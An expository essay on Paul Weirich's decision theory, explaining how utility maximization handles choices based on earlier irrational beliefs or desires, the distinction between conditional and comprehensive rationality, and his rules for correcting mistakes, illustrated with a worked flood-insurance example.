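# Paul Weirich on rational choice after earlier mistakes: conditional and comprehensive rationality

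## Utility maximization and the objection from earlier mistakes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among her options, especially when she is unsure of their outcomes. Its usual rule is that she should choose the option with the highest utility, a number that represents how strongly she wants an option or outcome, all things considered. The rule applies to the beliefs and desires she already has, and these may result from earlier mistakes. For example, she may have ignored evidence or let a grudge determine what she wants. She can then follow the rule exactly and still seem to choose irrationally.

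Paul Weirich, a philosopher at the University of Missouri, takes up this problem in *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004). He notes that decision theorists begin with agents who make no errors, have unlimited power to think and face tractable problems. He aims to drop these assumptions one by one while keeping as much as possible of the rule of maximizing utility. This project is needed because, as Morton (2005) points out in his review of the book, a theory made for perfect agents can require things that people cannot do, or things that they can do but that will turn out badly unless they follow up with something too hard for them.

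### Utility and expected utility

Weirich's notion of utility is broader than that of some economics textbooks, which equate utility with satisfaction or self-interest. In *Economic Rationality* (2004), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Rationality* (Mele and Rawling 2004), he counts all of an agent's goals toward utility, including altruistic ones. A father who gives up a holiday to pay for his daughter's schooling may well be maximizing utility.

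When an agent doesn't know what an option will lead to, she needs a way to combine the possibilities. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ and utilities u₁, u₂, … uₙ, then

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

In an invented example (not Weirich's), a homeowner can buy full flood insurance for 20. Without it, a flood would cost her 100. Her evidence supports a flood probability of 0.1, and for simplicity, her utilities are her costs with a minus sign. Going without insurance has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10. Buying it has a utility of −20 whether or not there is a flood, so she should go without. If the probability of a flood were above 0.2, her expected loss without insurance would exceed the price of the policy, and she should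 buy it.

Weirich treats an option's utility as equal to its expected utility because how much an agent wants a risky option depends on her information. The two would differ only if utility were relative to full information. A fully informed homeowner would know whether the flood was coming, so going without insurance would have a utility of either 0 or −100 for her, rather than −10.

Some economists define utility in terms of preferences, and preferences in terms of choices, so that anyone who chooses consistently maximizes utility by definition. Weirich's handbook chapter argues against this with an example. Suppose an agent's preferences among gambles look as if she gave some event a probability of 40 percent, when she actually gives it 60 percent. Her preferences are consistent but irrational. Weirich therefore takes utility to measure the actual strength of desire, which an observer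 may infer from preferences but which can also justify them. This gives the rule to maximize utility content, since people can now fail to follow it. It also exposes the rule to the objection from earlier mistakes, because utilities that reflect an agent's actual state of mind also reflect whatever is wrong with it.

### A standard of evaluation, and what "rational" means

Weirich defends utility maximization as a standard of evaluation, which a choice passes or fails however the agent reached it. Much criticism of the rule fails because it treats the rule as a decision procedure, which is a method for reaching a choice, such as "sleep on it." The economist Philippe Mongin, for example, argued that optimizing requires a decision to apply a principle of optimization, which requires a further decision about that decision, and so on without end. Weirich answers that the regress is a problem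 only for someone who uses the rule as a procedure, since a choice can meet the standard without anybody having decided to apply it. In the encyclopedia entry *Rationality* he adds that the best option rates highly under the standard whether the agent reviewed her options thoroughly or in haste. Thorough calculation can also have drawbacks, since a chess player who spends hours on one move may take the fun out of the game.

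The objection from mistakes differs from complaints about procedure, as a case in Morton's review helps to show. An investor takes his money out of the stock market because of an ominous horoscope, although he also has plenty of evidence that a crash is near. He picks the right option for a silly reason. His error is in how he reached the choice, so he can pass a test that looks only at the option chosen. An irrational fear of floods, by contrast, changes the probabilities and through them the utilities, so it can change which option passes the test.

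Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, uses "rational" in its ordinary sense of reasonable, in which an irrational choice is blameworthy. He does not define a rational choice as one that maximizes utility, because that definition would settle by stipulation whether rationality requires maximizing. Since irrational choices are blameworthy, failing to maximize is not irrational if the agent has a good excuse. She has one if no option has the highest utility because for every option there is a better one, if she cannot identify the best option, or if finding it would take more effort than the decision is worth.

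But these excuses protect only people who fall short of maximum utility. The objection from earlier mistakes concerns people who maximize utility and still seem to deserve blame, so an excuse for not maximizing doesn't help them.

### The assumption of a faultless past

An idealization is a simplifying assumption about agents or their circumstances. Weirich's 2018 paper illustrates the use of idealizations with an example from physics. Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, assuming constant temperature: P₁V₁ = P₂V₂. Physicists who drop that assumption need a more general law, P₁V₁/T₁ = P₂V₂/T₂, which includes temperature. In both models pressure tends to fall as volume grows, but in the second a rise in temperature can offset this tendency.

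Decision theorists can proceed in the same way. They can start with an agent who knows exactly what would happen under each option and maximizes utility by picking the option whose results she wants most. If she has only probabilities, the rule stays the same, but an option's utility becomes a probability-weighted average over its possible results. Other idealizations can be removed in a similar way. When deciding takes time and effort, Weirich's handbook chapter includes them in the decision's utility. When an agent's desires are too vague for exact numbers, Weirich borrows the statistician I. J. Good's principle that a rational decision maximizes utility under at least one precise assignment of probabilities and utilities that agrees with what she believes and wants.

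In the handbook chapter, Weirich idealizes by assuming that the agent has been perfectly rational up to the moment of decision and will be perfectly rational afterward, so that "her decision need not compensate for irrationality elsewhere." The objection concerns the assumption about her past. A mistake here is a failure of rationality in forming beliefs, desires or habits, or in making earlier choices. Bad luck and blameless ignorance don't count. If the homeowner trusts an official flood map that contains a misprint, her belief is false but she has made no mistake.

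Dropping this idealization is harder than dropping the assumption of full information, because earlier mistakes cast doubt on whether the agent's attitudes are the proper basis for assessing her choice. With uncertainty, decision costs and vague desires, they still are, and the theorist only has to work out how to use them.

### The objection step by step

The objection runs as follows.

1. A choice is rational if it maximizes the agent's utility.
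2. The utilities of her options depend on her beliefs and desires.
3. Her beliefs and desires may be irrational.
4. A choice that owes its high utility to an irrational belief or desire may itself be irrational.

Together, these four claims imply that some choices are both rational and irrational, so at least one of them must be rejected or restated.

Weirich advances maximization as a necessary condition of rationality for an ideal agent in ideal circumstances. The objection starts by treating it as a sufficient condition, but this difference doesn't answer the objection. In *Rationality*, Weirich cites a general principle that rationality is attainable, because "ought" implies "can." Suppose that every rational choice must maximize utility, that some rational choice is available, and that just one option has the highest utility. Then that option is the rational one, however the agent came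 to have those utilities. Even if a rational choice isn't always available, the result is awkward, because under the rule it is still irrational to choose the option that the agent's evidence supports.

The homeowner who can buy a 20-unit policy against a possible loss of 100 still has evidence that supports a flood probability of 0.1, but irrational fear now leads her to put it at 0.9. On her figure, going without insurance has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 0 = −90 and buying has −20, so buying is better by 70. On the evidence, going without has −10, so buying is worse by 10. She buys, and her choice is rational by the rule, but it is hard to call it reasonable when its only support is a fear she should not have given in to.

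Going without the policy wouldn't obviously be better for her. While she was still afraid, she would be accepting what she estimates to be an expected loss of 90 to save 20. Someone who did that would look careless, even if the evidence supported her choice. If the river floods the following week, she will be glad she bought the policy, but that would be luck and wouldn't make her estimate any more reasonable.

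The example works only if fear affects her choice solely by raising the probability she assigns to a flood. If insurance also gave her peace of mind worth more than 10, buying it would have the higher utility even at a probability of 0.1, since utility in Weirich's broad sense would have to include that relief. The error must also be large enough to change her choice. If fear had raised her estimate only from 0.1 to 0.15, going without insurance would have had an expected utility of −15, still better than the −20 from buying it, so she would have gone without it despite her mistake.

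Irrational desires cause the same trouble. Weirich's example in the handbook chapter is a utility assignment that comes from irrational anger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence supports a flood probability of 0.5 and the homeowner believes exactly that. Going without insurance has an expected utility of −50, and buying it should have one of −20. But she is irrationally furious with the insurer, and the thought of paying it anything lowers the utility of buying to −60 for her. She therefore maximizes utility by leaving the house uninsured, even though her probability estimate fits the evidence this time and only her desires are at fault.

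### The premise Weirich qualifies

Someone could resist the objection by denying that utilities should depend on the agent's actual beliefs. On this view, the frightened homeowner's utilities should be calculated using the probability that the evidence supports, 0.1, and the homeowner should go without. Weirich keeps utility subjective, so it reflects the agent's own goals and information. His rules for correcting mistakes before choosing bring his view closer to the evidence-based answer, but he does not make that answer part of the definition of utility.

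Others would deny that beliefs and desires can be irrational in the way the objection requires. In their introduction to the handbook, Mele and Rawling describe approaches on which rationality is a matter of internal consistency, so that an agent with false beliefs and perverse preferences may still be rational if they are consistent. They name Hume as the figure most often associated with the idea that perverse preferences can be rational. On a strict version of the view, the frightened homeowner is rational because she assigns probabilities of 0.9 to a flood and 0.1 to no flood, which add up to 1, and acts accordingly. This avoids the objection, but it leaves no grounds for criticizing a probability that comes from panic, as long as it is consistent with the rest of her opinions. Weirich doesn't take this approach. In the encyclopedia entry, he describes rationality as requiring justified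 beliefs and sensible goals as well as judicious decisions, and he thinks that even some basic preferences are irrational. Preferring the smaller of two goods just because it will arrive sooner may be one of them.

Weirich qualifies the opening premise, that a choice is rational if it maximizes utility. In *Utility Maximization Generalized*, Weirich (2008) observes that a typical version of the principle evaluates decisions comprehensively and relies on idealizations. The objection relies on the comprehensive evaluation but drops the idealizations. The premise holds for an agent with a faultless past. She has no irrational fear, so her estimate is 0.1 and she goes without insurance. The frightened homeowner is therefore not a counterexample to the principle when it is limited to such agents.

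This reply is not enough by itself. Circumstances are always nonideal, as Morton says in the first line of his review, and nobody meets the condition of never having made a mistake. Weirich does maintain that the ideal keeps some authority as a goal for the rest of us, so a decision that falls short of it is open to criticism even when a good excuse weakens the charge of irrationality. But that criticism doesn't reach the frightened homeowner, who did maximize utility, though from a bad starting point. To reach a verdict on her, Weirich has to say that the purchase is rational given her belief and may be irrational once the belief is assessed too.

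## Conditional and comprehensive rationality

A choice is conditionally rational if it is rational when an evaluator takes some background feature for granted, such as the agent's beliefs. It is comprehensively rational if it is rational when the evaluator takes nothing relevant for granted, and so also assesses the beliefs and desires behind it. The frightened homeowner's purchase is conditionally rational, given her inflated estimate of the flood risk, but comprehensively irrational, assuming she has no excuse for her fear.

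In the handbook chapter, Weirich notes that we sometimes call a decision rational given the agent's beliefs but irrational all things considered, because the beliefs were irrational. We do the same when someone picks the best of the options he considered but overlooked better ones. Suppose that the homeowner calmly and correctly puts the probability of a flood at 0.5, so that going without insurance has an expected utility of −50. She buys the policy for 20, although a minute's search would have turned up the same cover for 12. Her choice is rational given the two options she considered, but irrational all things considered because her search was inadequate. Her beliefs about the flood and her desires are not at fault.

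An evaluator who gives a conditional verdict therefore has to state what he is holding fixed. If he holds fixed this homeowner's flood estimate but not her list of options, her purchase fails the test. If he holds the list fixed too, the test becomes easier to pass, and someone who thinks of only one option cannot fail it. People can still fail it in ordinary cases, as the frightened homeowner would if she went without insurance.

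### Utility maximization as a conditional standard

In Weirich's case of irrational anger, the homeowner who is furious with her insurer is rational, given her utilities, to leave the house uninsured. But Weirich holds that when utilities come from irrational anger, a comprehensive evaluation may favor a decision that fails to maximize them. Here that would presumably mean buying the policy, which she would have done if she had been calmer.

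He concludes that if the theory's idealizations do not remove an agent's mistakes, "utility maximization is a standard of conditional rationality only." The rule takes her utilities as given and requires her choice to fit them. The qualification makes no difference for an ideal agent with a faultless past, whose utilities would be rational anyway.

Other decision theorists already give the rule a similarly limited role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the usual theory as a minimal account of rationality. It concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together and sets aside whether her desires are appropriate and her beliefs reasonable. Weirich wants to include those questions. In his 2018 paper, he holds that maximization fully explains the rationality of a real choice only together with the rationality of the agent's utilities, and with her abilities and situation.

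An evaluator can't condemn every choice that involves a mistake, because then hardly anyone would ever choose rationally. *Rationality* describes evaluation as a complex assessment of how significant the mistaken beliefs are, and gives the example of an agent whose beliefs, if corrected, would support a different act. A mistake presumably counts for less if the corrected beliefs would support the same act. For example, if panic had raised the homeowner's estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, either figure would have given her good grounds for buying.

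Weirich's term "comprehensive utility" is distinct from comprehensive rationality. The 2018 paper defines it as an evaluation of the whole world that would result if the agent took an option, including past events and others that her choice cannot affect. The handbook chapter defines it as a utility broad enough to reflect any reason for taking the option. Under both definitions, the evaluation is the agent's own and includes any errors she has brought to it. The frightened homeowner's purchase therefore has the highest comprehensive utility among her options but is still comprehensively irrational.

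### The analogy with conditional probability

The word "given" is easy to misread. According to *Rationality*, conditional rationality has a structure like that of conditional probability, and "act A is rational given background feature B" should not be confused with either of two similar claims:

- The conditional "if B, then the agent does A" is rational.
- The conditional "if B, then A is rational" is true.

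The probability of a conditional can differ from a conditional probability. Weirich doesn't work out this comparison, but a fair die can illustrate it. The probability of a six given an even number is 1/3, because one of the three even faces is a six. The conditional "if the die lands even, it lands on six," understood as true whenever the die lands odd or on six, has a probability of 2/3, because four of the six faces make it true.

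Rationality works in a similar way. Consider the conditional "if the homeowner is still afraid at noon, she buys from the most expensive insurer." She could rationally make it true by calming down before noon and buying nothing. But if another insurer sells the same cover for less, buying from the most expensive one is not rational given her fear.

The die also shows why the other reading is wrong. Suppose it has landed on an even number but nobody has looked. On the available evidence, the probability of a six is still 1/6. So the conditional "if the die landed even, the probability of a six is 1/3" is false, even though the probability of a six given an even number is 1/3.

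The objection from earlier mistakes depends on a similar confusion. Its inference from "she believes that a flood is very likely" to "her purchase is rational" would be valid if the rule were "if she has that belief, then her purchase is rational." On Weirich's account, the rule supports only the claim that her purchase is rational given the belief, and having the belief does not remove that qualification. Her purchase can therefore be comprehensively irrational without contradiction.

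The analogy with probability has a limit, however. Someone who learns that the die landed even should raise her probability of a six to 1/3, and she can then drop the words "given an even number." The homeowner's critics already know that she has the belief, but they can't drop "given her belief," because the belief itself is open to criticism. They would first have to establish that it was rational and that nothing else relevant had gone wrong. The analogy shows that dropping the condition requires a further premise, but the theory of rationality explains why that premise fails here.

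### What an agent should do and how others rate it

Morton considers Weirich's more limited forms of evaluation the most original and interesting idea in the book. When conditions are not ideal, a decision can have faults that only partly discredit it. One distinction he reports is between a choice, the mental act of selecting an option, and a decision, the process that leads to it. The investor who trusted his horoscope made the right choice through a flawed decision. If the market rises after all, his choice will turn out badly, even though it was correct given his evidence.

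The frightened homeowner, by contrast, reasons correctly from a bad estimate. In Morton's terms, her decision is good relative to bad beliefs. A theory that only separated choices from the processes behind them would therefore miss what is wrong with her purchase.

Morton also reports that Weirich uses "should" in a special way. An agent should make the decision that is most rational given her possibly mistaken beliefs. If the homeowner can't overcome her fear, the recommended decision is to buy the policy, though we may still rate the purchase as irrational. If she can overcome it, the recommendation may change, because Weirich's rules require her to correct such mistakes before she chooses.

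An act can be both recommended and irrational, because a recommendation has to start from the agent's current situation. A driver who has carelessly missed her exit should take the next one, but her detour is still the result of careless driving. Similarly, the homeowner needs to know what to do while she is afraid, and advising her doesn't excuse the fear.

Bermúdez (2010) finds a related conflict between assessing choices and guiding them when an agent resolutely keeps to a plan over a series of choices. He argues that her resolve seems compelling from a different perspective than the one from which it can guide her action. In both cases, a standard can be good for judging an agent but of little use to her when she has to act.

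### Wide-scope and narrow-scope requirements

Philosophers who study rational requirements have a parallel debate about how to prevent a bad attitude from justifying whatever follows from it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of Ava, an environmental activist who believes she ought to extinguish all human life. It seems irrational to believe that one ought to do something without intending to do it. But it would be strange if rationality required Ava to intend to kill everyone.

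The debate is about how to state the requirement. Let B stand for "she believes that she ought to do it," I for "she intends to do it," and R for "rationality requires that." A narrow-scope requirement has the form

B → R(I),

where the arrow means "if … then." Since Ava has the belief, it follows that rationality requires her to have the intention. A wide-scope requirement has the form

R(B → I).

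This requires only that she not hold the belief while lacking the intention. She can comply by forming the intention or by giving up the belief, and the requirement doesn't specify which.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall made a closely related point in 1983, two decades before Weirich's book. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip recount, he imagined Jo, who intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. Jo would be irrational not to intend to use a cleaver, but it doesn't follow that Jo has a reason to use one. Darwall called such requirements principles of "relative rationality," and he treated the rule of maximizing subjective utility the same way.

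Of the two readings that Weirich rejects, "the conditional is rational" closely resembles a wide-scope requirement, and "if B, then A is rational" closely resembles a narrow-scope one. Like defenders of wide-scope requirements, Weirich wants to block the inference from a bad attitude to an unqualified verdict, but he blocks it differently. The frightened homeowner could satisfy a wide-scope requirement by giving up her estimate, and the requirement alone would not settle whether she should buy. Weirich's conditional verdict holds the estimate fixed and applies to the purchase itself.

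The contrast is less sharp if Worsnip (2015), in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers*, is right about ordinary language. He argues that what words such as "require" express varies with context, so narrow-scope statements can be true because of requirements that are fundamentally wide-scope. Someone could then truly say that the homeowner has to buy, given what she believes, without accepting a narrow-scope requirement.

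A larger difference is that the scope debate concerns structural rationality, which is the coherence of a person's attitudes. Demircioglu combines the two views in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality* (2024), arguing that every move from incoherence to coherence is structurally rational, but that in some cases it also matters how a person gets there. This is still a standard of coherence, which the frightened homeowner's probabilities already meet. She fails at what Kiesewetter and Worsnip call substantive rationality, which is responding to reasons. Their example is belief in astrology, which seems irrational because the evidence is against it, whether or not it fits the believer's other attitudes.

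Comprehensive rationality has to include both kinds of assessment. It should depend on the agent's evidence rather than on the facts, or the homeowner who trusted a misprinted flood map would count as irrational. Similarly, Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, find an evidence-relative understanding of reasons the most promising basis for an account of substantive rationality, although they think it is hard to make precise.

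### An answer or a new label

A critic could accept everything about conditional verdicts and still doubt that the purchase is irrational in any further sense. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses people who pay more for a particular airline because they overestimate the risk of a crash. He denies that this is a practical failure or violates decision theory's norms. On such a view, the homeowner has an irrational belief but makes a rational choice, which removes both the objection and the need for a second verdict on the same choice.

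In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome offers a test with a similar result. An act is rational if the person would be no less rational doing it than not doing it. If the homeowner believes she ought to buy, not buying would put her intentions in conflict with that belief, on top of whatever is already wrong with her, so buying passes. Broome also rejects the substantive sense of "rational." He imagines someone who ought to turn left but firmly believes, on strong but misleading evidence, that he ought to turn right. Broome thinks only a philosopher would call turning left rational.

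That example does not count against Weirich, since a person misled by strong evidence has made no mistake. A comprehensive evaluation can therefore approve of his turning right. But the example does make it harder to say that the homeowner ought to go without insurance while she is still afraid. Weirich can still call her purchase irrational without calling the alternative rational.

The case for a comprehensive verdict on the choice, and not only on the belief, rests partly on the link Weirich sees between irrationality and blame. We blame people for what they do out of panic or spite as well as for the panic or spite itself. This gives the case some support but doesn't settle it, because Schwarz could reply that the blame belongs to the attitude and only seems to attach to the act.

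The anger case gives Weirich a better argument. If the only fault lies in the homeowner's desires, then leaving the house uninsured is the rational choice for her. If a comprehensive evaluation can support buying insurance against her utilities, the two views disagree about what she should choose, and the distinction is more than a new label. But Weirich then needs a rule for when an agent should depart from her utilities and in which direction. Without one, calling a choice "comprehensively irrational" would add little beyond noting that something had gone wrong earlier. In the handbook chapter he leaves how the two standards interact as a research project, and *Realistic Decision Theory* proposes rules for it.

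## How a rational choice makes up for earlier mistakes

The compensation principle requires a comprehensively rational choice to make up for the agent's earlier mistakes. The homeowner makes up for her panic by not letting it determine whether she buys the policy. In the abstract of *Realistic Decision Theory*, Weirich advocates "reasonable attempts to correct unacceptable mistakes before deciding." So the requirement has limits, since a reasonable attempt can fail and an agent may leave some mistakes uncorrected.

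### The two rules and the principle of acceptability

Morton reports two rules from the book. The first is for agents who make mistakes but have few limits on their ability to correct them: "Decide in a way that maximizes utility after correcting relevant corrigible mistakes." A corrigible mistake is one that the agent can correct before she chooses. Such an agent checks how she acquired her beliefs and her provisional evaluations of outcomes, corrects what she can, and only then maximizes utility. The frightened homeowner might notice that her estimate of 0.9 for the probability of a flood came from a disaster film, while the flood records in her desk support 0.1. She would lower her estimate and go without insurance, because going without would have a utility of −10 and buying it would have a utility of −20.

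Weirich asks only that agents with limited powers of thought make a reasonable effort, before maximizing, to correct relevant mistakes that can be corrected. Morton notes that this rule also covers someone who can think as hard as she likes but for whom the extra thinking may not be worthwhile. She should correct the mistakes that it makes sense to correct, given her abilities and what correcting them would take. Presumably a mistake is relevant only if it bears on the decision, so the homeowner can leave her irrational suspicions about a neighbor uncorrected for now.

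The rules lead to a principle of acceptability, which requires a rational decision to have the highest utility "with respect to circumstances in which unacceptable mistakes are corrected." To apply it, an evaluator replaces each unacceptable mistake with the attitude the agent would have without it, leaves her acceptable mistakes in place, and checks which option then has the highest utility. A mistake is acceptable if it does not count against the present choice, for instance because she can't reasonably be expected to correct it. Weirich doesn't define precisely when a mistake is uncorrectable. Morton imagines that Weirich sensibly thinks the topic doesn't need a precise definition.

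Even without that definition, an agent can use the principle to determine when to depart from her utilities and in which direction, as the anger case required. In that case, going without insurance had an expected utility of −50, and the homeowner's anger at the insurer lowered the utility of buying from −20 to −60. If a short walk would calm her, her anger is easy to correct and therefore unacceptable. The evaluator then uses −20, and buying is the rational choice even if she is still angry when she buys. If nothing would calm her in time, the anger may be acceptable. If it is, the evaluator uses −60, and going without insurance maximizes utility.

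### Mistakes that an agent may leave alone

Morton lists several kinds of mistake that even an agent with great powers of correction cannot correct, or no longer needs to.

Some mistakes leave an agent with attitudes that later turn out to be well founded. Weirich describes someone who prefers trains because of an irrational fear of flying, and then discovers how comfortable trains are. Her preference began as a mistake, but she now has good reason to keep it. Whether she may base a choice on that preference depends on the reasons she has now, however she acquired it.

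But those reasons may not justify the full strength of her preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comforts of the train are worth 30 to her and her remaining fear adds 50. If flying would save her time worth 20, she would take the train even without the fear. If it would save time worth 60, she takes the train only because she is afraid. She may rely on the train's comforts in both cases, but in the second the fear changes her choice, and she has to correct it if she reasonably can.

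Other mistakes permanently change the agent's options. The calm homeowner who overlooked a cheaper policy could still have corrected her mistake by searching. But suppose she carelessly threw the cheaper offer away last month and it has expired. Now she can only pay 20 or accept an expected loss of 50, so buying the policy today is rational despite her earlier carelessness.

Weirich's 2018 paper offers a way to see why such losses drop out of the comparison, although the paper deals with agents who make no mistakes. He defines an option's consequences as the events that would occur if the agent took it and that she could prevent by taking another option. His example is John, who is deciding whether to exercise and cares only about being healthy and being wise. John will be healthy only if he exercises, but he will be wise either way. Let U be an option's comprehensive utility and IU be intrinsic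 utility, which evaluates something by its logical implications alone. Then

U(exercise) = IU(healthy) + IU(wise)

U(no exercise) = IU(not healthy) + IU(wise).

The last term is the same in both lines, so John can ignore it and get the same ranking. Likewise, the homeowner has lost the discount whether or not she buys today, so the loss gives her no reason to prefer either option.

The past still matters when it affects an option's consequences. Weirich imagines wanting to be the first king of Antarctica. Becoming king now would fulfill that desire only if Antarctica has never had a king. Similarly, if the homeowner carelessly let an old policy lapse and her insurer therefore imposes a waiting period, the delay is a consequence of buying now, and she has to take it into account.

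Morton's list also includes bad habits that the agent is powerless to affect. Suppose the homeowner always skims contracts, and nothing she does today could change that. The habit may lead her to misjudge a policy, but she can't choose today as a careful reader would. If she could break the habit with six months' practice, it could be acceptable in today's decision but unacceptable in next year's, because she would have had time to correct it.

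### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a corrigible mistake is acceptable often depends on the price of correcting it. Suppose that an hour with the flood records would bring the frightened homeowner's estimate down from 0.9 to 0.1. If the review costs her 4 in time and effort, then reviewing and not buying gives

−4 + (−10) = −14,

which is better than the −20 from buying at once. She ought to do the review, and if she skips it her fear is an unacceptable mistake. If the review costs 15, reviewing and not buying gives −25, which is worse than −20. The review is then not worth its cost, and she may buy the policy with her estimate uncorrected.

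The break-even cost of a review is 10, because the policy's price exceeds the expected loss, given the evidence, by 10. It would be higher in a bigger decision. If a landlord had the same fear about ten such houses, one review could save 100, so a cost of 15 would not excuse skipping it.

Better tools can also make an acceptable mistake unacceptable. Weirich argues in the 2018 paper that when efficient, cost-free procedures for finding the best option become available, they remove an excuse and raise the standard for a rational choice. If a free online map cut the cost of the homeowner's review from 15 to 4, the same purchase, made from the same fear, would become irrational.

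Morton objects that trying to maximize utility might give worse results than a simpler method, such as satisficing (taking the first satisfactory option), even if the agent left her expensive mistakes uncorrected. Since Weirich counts the time and effort of deciding, using such a shortcut may itself maximize utility. Morton suggests that it might even be rational, early in life, to make one maximizing decision never to maximize again.

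The distinction between standards and procedures removes some of the strangeness, since a person who has stopped calculating can still choose options that maximize utility. But a lifelong policy would also cover occasions when an easy review would prevent a bad choice. The principle of acceptability would count against those choices even if adopting the policy had been rational.

### Mistakes the agent does and does not recognize

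An acknowledged mistake is one that the agent recognizes as a mistake when she chooses. Suppose the homeowner realizes that panic has raised her estimate, although she is still at 0.9 and doesn't know what the right figure is. Let q be how likely she thinks it is that a review would bring her down to 0.1. If it didn't, she would buy the policy after all. With a review cost of c, her expected utility from reviewing is

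q(−10) + (1 − q)(−20) − c = −20 + 10q − c.

At a cost of 4, the review is worth doing if q is above 0.4. If she puts q at 0.7, reviewing has an expected utility of −17, against −20 for buying at once. Buying at once is then irrational even conditionally, given what she believes about her panic. It is conditionally rational only if the evaluator holds her flood estimate fixed and ignores her opinion of that estimate. Her attitudes conflict, because someone who fully trusted a figure of 0.9 wouldn't expect a review to lower it so much. Such conflict is typical of acknowledged mistakes.

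If she doesn't recognize her mistake, the review seems to her not worth its price. By her figures, there is a one in ten chance that no flood will come, in which case she could skip the policy and save the 20 it costs. Even a perfect forecast would therefore be worth only 0.1 × 20 = 2 to her, less than the 4 she would pay for the review. Given her beliefs, it is rational for her to skip the review and buy the policy.

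The comprehensive verdict can be different, because Weirich's rules apply to corrigible mistakes whether or not the agent recognizes them. Whether her effort is reasonable can't depend entirely on how things look to her while she is making the mistake. Otherwise, a large enough mistake would be excused because it made correcting it seem pointless. If ordinary care would have led the homeowner to check her records, her purchase is still comprehensively irrational.

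Failing to notice a mistake is not an excuse by itself, but the difficulty of noticing it can be. According to Weirich's entry *Rationality*, holding inconsistent beliefs is irrational unless something excuses it, such as the difficulty of spotting the inconsistency. An ideal agent has to believe every logical consequence of her beliefs, but less is required of real people. A homeowner who believes both that her street has never flooded and that it floods every spring has no such excuse. She might have one if she could find the contradiction only through a long calculation from river data.

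Why she missed the mistake also matters. She may not realize that the film affected her, which is ignorance about her own mind. Or she may think that a strong feeling of dread is good evidence of a flood, in which case she is wrong about what rationality requires. Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that mistakes about what rationality requires are mistakes of rationality. If he is right, her view about dread is a second mistake, so it can't make her panic a case of blameless ignorance. She could still have an excuse for the second mistake if she had no realistic way of finding out that she was wrong, since a mistake of rationality may be hard to avoid.

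### Correcting a belief and choosing as if it were corrected

A person can't correct a belief just by deciding to. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich treats degrees of belief as primarily passive responses to evidence, and denies that they or degrees of desire can be evaluated as acts. The homeowner can't choose to lower her estimate from 0.9 to 0.1, though reading the records or waiting until she feels calmer may change it. But she does control whether she buys the policy, so she could choose as if her estimate were 0.1 even while it remains 0.9.

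The two rules Morton reports concern correction. The principle of acceptability is also a test of the option chosen, and a person can pass it without correcting anything. Suppose the homeowner skips a review that would cost her 4, then turns the policy down because a coin landed tails. Her choice is right because her corrected estimate would support it, but the way she reached it is as bad as the horoscope investor's.

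If she can't shed the belief, Weirich doesn't seem to require her to choose as if she had. The evaluator keeps her fear fixed when applying the principle, so buying has the highest utility. This agrees with his special use of "should," which starts from the beliefs she actually has. The same holds if she tries to shed the belief and fails. If she pays 4 for the review and her belief remains at 0.9, she should still buy, for a total of −24. That is worse than if she had never tried, but she made a reasonable effort.

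The case for choosing as if she had corrected her mistake is strongest when she knows the correct figure. Suppose she accepts that her records support a degree of belief of 0.1 but still can't stop expecting a flood. Going without insurance would then save her an expected 10, and she can work this out from what she knows. Weirich's account may allow her to take the saving, depending on her state of mind. He recognizes that people sometimes irrationally believe things to which they assign a low degree of belief. If she is doing this, her degree of belief is already 0.1, and she maximizes utility in the ordinary way by going without. If her degree of belief is still 0.9, the rules favor buying.

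The case is harder if the homeowner could have corrected her mistake earlier but no longer can. Suppose she had a week to read the records but didn't, and the insurer's offer closes in a minute. If only her present abilities counted, she could make any mistake acceptable by waiting until she could no longer correct it. Counting the wasted week against her fits the compensation principle better. Buying is then what she should do now, but it is still irrational overall. Morton reports that the principle of acceptability allows dilemmas in which every act open to an agent is irrational, although a rational decision is possible for her. The homeowner may face such a dilemma at the deadline, since buying gives in to a fear she had time to correct and not buying is reckless by her own estimate.

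### Weirich's later work

In *Utility Maximization Generalized* (2008), Weirich continues the project of the earlier book. He removes some of the usual idealizations and adjusts the principle of utility maximization accordingly, extending it to imperfectly rational agents.

In *Rational Responses to Risks*, Weirich (2020) develops standards for attitudes to risks and for acts that affect them. These standards help more in identifying mistakes than in making up for them. He distinguishes the chance of a bad event, such as a flood, from the risk of an act, which depends on the act's possible outcomes. The homeowner's panic is a mistake about the chance of a flood. Someone who correctly put that chance at 0.1 might still reasonably dislike the gamble of going uninsured, in which she would lose either nothing or 100. If avoiding that gamble were worth more than 10 to her, she could buy the policy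 without having made a mistake.

In the book on imprecise probabilities, Weirich returns to idealized agents. When he tests a principle of rationality, he assumes that the agent is rational in every respect except possibly in complying with that principle, and he leaves wider cases to later generalizations. He also points out that reflection cannot make up for a lack of information, which limits what correction can achieve. A review can remove the effect of panic on the homeowner's estimate, but it can't supply flood records that nobody kept. She might end up with a range of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.3 instead of a single figure. Going without insurance would then have an expected utility somewhere between −10 and −30, against −20 for buying. Under the principle Weirich borrows from Good, either choice would be rational.

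## Agents who cannot find their mistakes or will make more

Under Weirich's two rules, an agent should correct the mistakes she reasonably can and then maximize utility. In his review, Morton describes three ways this could go wrong. Deciding carefully may not be worth the effort, the agent may be unable to tell which of her beliefs need correcting, and a good choice now may depend on a later choice that she will get wrong.

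### Satisficing and the cost of deciding

The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing because people rarely have all their options in front of them. Someone selling a house can take the first satisfactory offer instead of holding out for the best one. In the handbook chapter, Weirich replies that this rule is incomplete until someone specifies what counts as satisfactory and how to search. The seller's minimum price should drop quickly if disaster is near, and it should rise to the highest attainable price when finding the best offer is easy. With such details filled in, satisficing may be a way of maximizing utility that takes into account the time and effort of deciding.

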